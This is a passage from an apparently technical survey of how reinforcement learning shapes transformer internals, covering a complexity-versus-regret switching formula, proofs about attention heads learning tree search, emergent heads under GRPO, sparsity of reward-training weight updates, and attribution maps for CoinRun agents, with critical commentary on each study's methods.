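$$nG_1 + \lambda_1 \log n = nG_2 + \lambda_2 \log n$$

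Write $\delta G = G_1 - G_2$ for the regret that the complex policy saves, and $\delta\lambda = \lambda_2 - \lambda_1$ for its extra complexity. Collecting terms gives the number of episodes at which the preference switches:

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

If the complex policy has an LLC higher by 20 and a regret lower by 0.1, the right-hand side is 200 and $n^*$ is about 1,460. After 1,000 episodes, the complex policy's regret term is lower by 100 but its complexity term is higher by 138, so the simple policy is favored. After 2,000 episodes, these differences are 200 and 152, so the complex policy is favored.

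Nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like this learner, and Elliott and colleagues call the connection an open problem. The formula also needs a condition that holds automatically for optimal policies in a deterministic environment. Researchers must check it separately for suboptimal policies, such as those in the first two phases. The experiment tested only the direction of the changes, and the theory didn't predict at which step any of them would occur.

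If the analogy holds, an agent could keep an unwanted policy only because that policy is simpler and training ended too early. In one run, if training had ended at step 2,000, the agent would still have been heading for the corner.

### Heads in transformers trained by reward from scratch

There appears to be no published study that tracks individual heads across the checkpoints of a large transformer agent trained from scratch on reward. The closest results are for very small networks, and most are proofs.

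In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that looks for a goal in a hidden tree. At each step it sees which node it is at and whether that node is a branching point, a dead end or the goal. It can go up or choose one of the branches below. An episode ends without reward if the agent repeats an action at the same node, so it has to remember which actions it has tried there.

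Two attention heads are enough for this. The first finds earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of the actions the agent took there. The second detects the type of node and favours going up at a dead end and down at a branching point.

Suppose a node has three branches. The first head subtracts a total of 20, split equally among the branches already tried. The second adds 1 to the score of every branch and subtracts 3 from the score for going up. After two branches have failed, each of them scores −10 + 1 = −9, the third scores 1, and going up scores −3, so the agent tries the third. After all three have failed, each scores about −5.7, so going up, still at −3, becomes the best choice.

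Yang and colleagues proved that training on reward alone can produce this mechanism in stages. On trees one level deep, the agent learns to return from dead ends and avoid repeating itself. On trees two levels deep, it learns to leave a branching point once it has tried every branch. The same agent then succeeds on deeper trees.

However, the researchers had set most entries of the attention matrices to zero in advance. The first head could compare only nodes and copy only actions, while the second could compare and copy only node types. So the design largely fixed what each head would do, and training determined how strongly each one acted.

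Whether such a mechanism forms can depend on the training tasks. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer without softmax that is given the links of two separate chains and a starting point. The network earns a reward for naming the end of the chain that contains the starting point, after any number of intermediate steps. It could eventually get there by wandering back and forth, but training on reward leads it to follow the chain directly, provided that enough problems start near the end. Without these easier problems, its behaviour hardly changes even after a training time exponential in the length of the chain. If a head fails to form in a real agent, the training tasks may therefore be the reason.

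*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) measures attention in a transformer with one layer and one head. The measurements are averaged over one fixed dataset, so changes in the data can't explain the results. When the network learned from examples, attention to the plan's target peaked early and then declined. With two methods of learning from reward, attention to the target rose throughout training, ending above 95% with one of them. Because the network has only one head, these results can't show how multiple heads divide up the work.

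### Heads that appear in post-training

More evidence about individual heads comes from language models already trained to predict text. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared two ways of training such models further on maths problems: imitating worked solutions, and GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. These models answer questions rather than act in an environment, but many language-model agents go through both kinds of training.

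Park and colleagues looked for new heads every 100 training steps:

1. They paired two prompts, each with a maths problem and the opening of an answer. One opening was in the style of the original model and the other in the style of the further-trained model.
2. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts.
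3. They kept the 5,000 strongest connections and then removed those below a threshold.
4. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the further-trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

Park and colleagues list 34 emergent heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training on examples, and 19 or 20 after training on reward, depending on the problems used. During training on examples, about half of the heads appeared within 100 steps and most of them persisted. During training on reward, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward. They describe this as a search that tries out heads and prunes those that don't help.

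The results could have simpler explanations. GRPO does not evaluate individual heads. With a threshold of 0.1, a connection whose strength falls from 0.101 to 0.099 is dropped from the circuit, which can remove a head as well. The main comparison also used a learning rate 40 times higher for training on examples than for training on reward, so the size of the training steps may explain some of the difference.

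The prompts are a bigger problem. For each model, Park and colleagues used an answer in that model's own style as the main prompt and one in the other style as the altered prompt. A head can therefore count as emergent because the input changed, just as an agent's head can seem to change when its episodes do. Their results for Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, show that this can happen. Many more heads were active when the reasoning was turned off, even though the weights were the same. Running both models on both styles of prompt would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompts.

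They also tested some of the heads by scaling their outputs in the original model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three maths benchmarks.

| Change to the original model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Heads from training on examples, × 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| Heads from training on reward, × 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
| Heads from training on reward, × 0.5 | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |

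Strengthening the reward-trained heads raised the MATH score and lowered the AIME score, and so did weakening them. This suggests that the original model is sensitive to any change in these heads, since strengthening them should have raised the AIME score if they carried a skill that helps with AIME problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 13.3% to 3.3% is equivalent to three problems.

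Removing emergent heads gave mixed results too. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on another model's solutions, zeroing 5 to 10 of them lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Zeroing heads from a trivia task in the smaller model reduced every maths score to zero, so removing a few heads can damage the whole model. Park and colleagues piloted a milder method, mean ablation, but it lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50% whether they ablated emergent heads or heads found only in the original model's circuit.

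They acknowledge that their circuits depend on the exact prompts chosen and that polysemantic heads could make the method's results misleading. They tested only Qwen models and one Llama model. In the Llama model, reward training activated many more heads after step 500, and the pattern looked more like the one seen in training on examples. The contrast between stable and changing heads may therefore not be a general difference between the two kinds of training.

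### How many weights change

If reward training changed only a small part of a network, researchers could look for new mechanisms there. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reward training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten language models, while training on examples changed 85% to 94%. In two cases, they repeated the reward training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got nearly identical models.

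Part of this result arises because these models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a total change of 0.00001 disappears in rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any difference up to 0.00001 as no change, so a weight that grew by 5%, from 0.0001 to 0.000105, would count as unchanged.

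Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that accounts for number format and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same. They got 54% for the maths model DeepScaleR-1.5B, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, got 77% for the same model with the fixed cutoff. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite other researchers who found that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored more precisely.

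Rounding isn't the whole explanation, because the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates can add up. Zhu and colleagues compared five reward-trained versions of one model, made with different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrices, the sets of weights that changed in two versions had an average overlap of 0.58 (1 means identical sets), compared with 0.43 expected by chance. So reward training seems to favour certain weights in a given model.

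Wu and colleagues found that the updates of two such models were nearly at right angles. Two runs can change the same weights and still have updates at right angles, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1). They also followed reward training over checkpoints and found that the share of changed weights gradually grew while accuracy went up and down.

None of this narrows the search to a few heads. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread over nearly all the matrices, so almost every head probably contains some of them. A head can also behave differently when only its inputs have changed. Checkpoints from reward training are best saved in a high-precision format, since rounding can hide small changes between them.

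### Attribution pictures at five checkpoints

Some researchers track an agent's training with images showing which parts of the screen affect its output. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) did this for five agents in the platform game CoinRun, at five checkpoints from step 0 to step 995,000. One agent used a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

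Pandev used Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Grad-CAM combines the outputs of a convolutional layer with gradients to highlight the regions that affect the agent's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output to score how much each pixel contributed to it. Pandev describes the results as the evolution of the agents' "attention", but the pictures don't show the weights of attention heads. In the transformer agent, the convolutional layers come before the heads, so Grad-CAM can show where on the screen useful information came from, but not which head carried it.

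The highlighted regions covered 35.2% of the screen for the transformer agent and 33.0% for a similarly rewarded agent without a transformer. The comparison covers only one game and has no measure of variation between runs, so the gap is too small to attribute to the transformer.

Pandev also trained an image-compression network on the frames that each agent saw, and took sharp reconstructions as a sign that the agent had good internal representations. However, the network never received the agent's activations, so its results describe only the frames, and agents that behave differently see different frames. To compare the agents' representations, a researcher would have to give all the agents the same frames and study their activations.

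Attribution pictures can be evidence that a checkpoint's output was sensitive to a particular region of a particular frame. The picture from step 0 is a useful baseline because anything highlighted there can't be the result of training. If every checkpoint receives the same frames, researchers can also use a series of pictures to estimate when the agent began to respond to an obstacle, then ablate heads at the checkpoints before and after that point.
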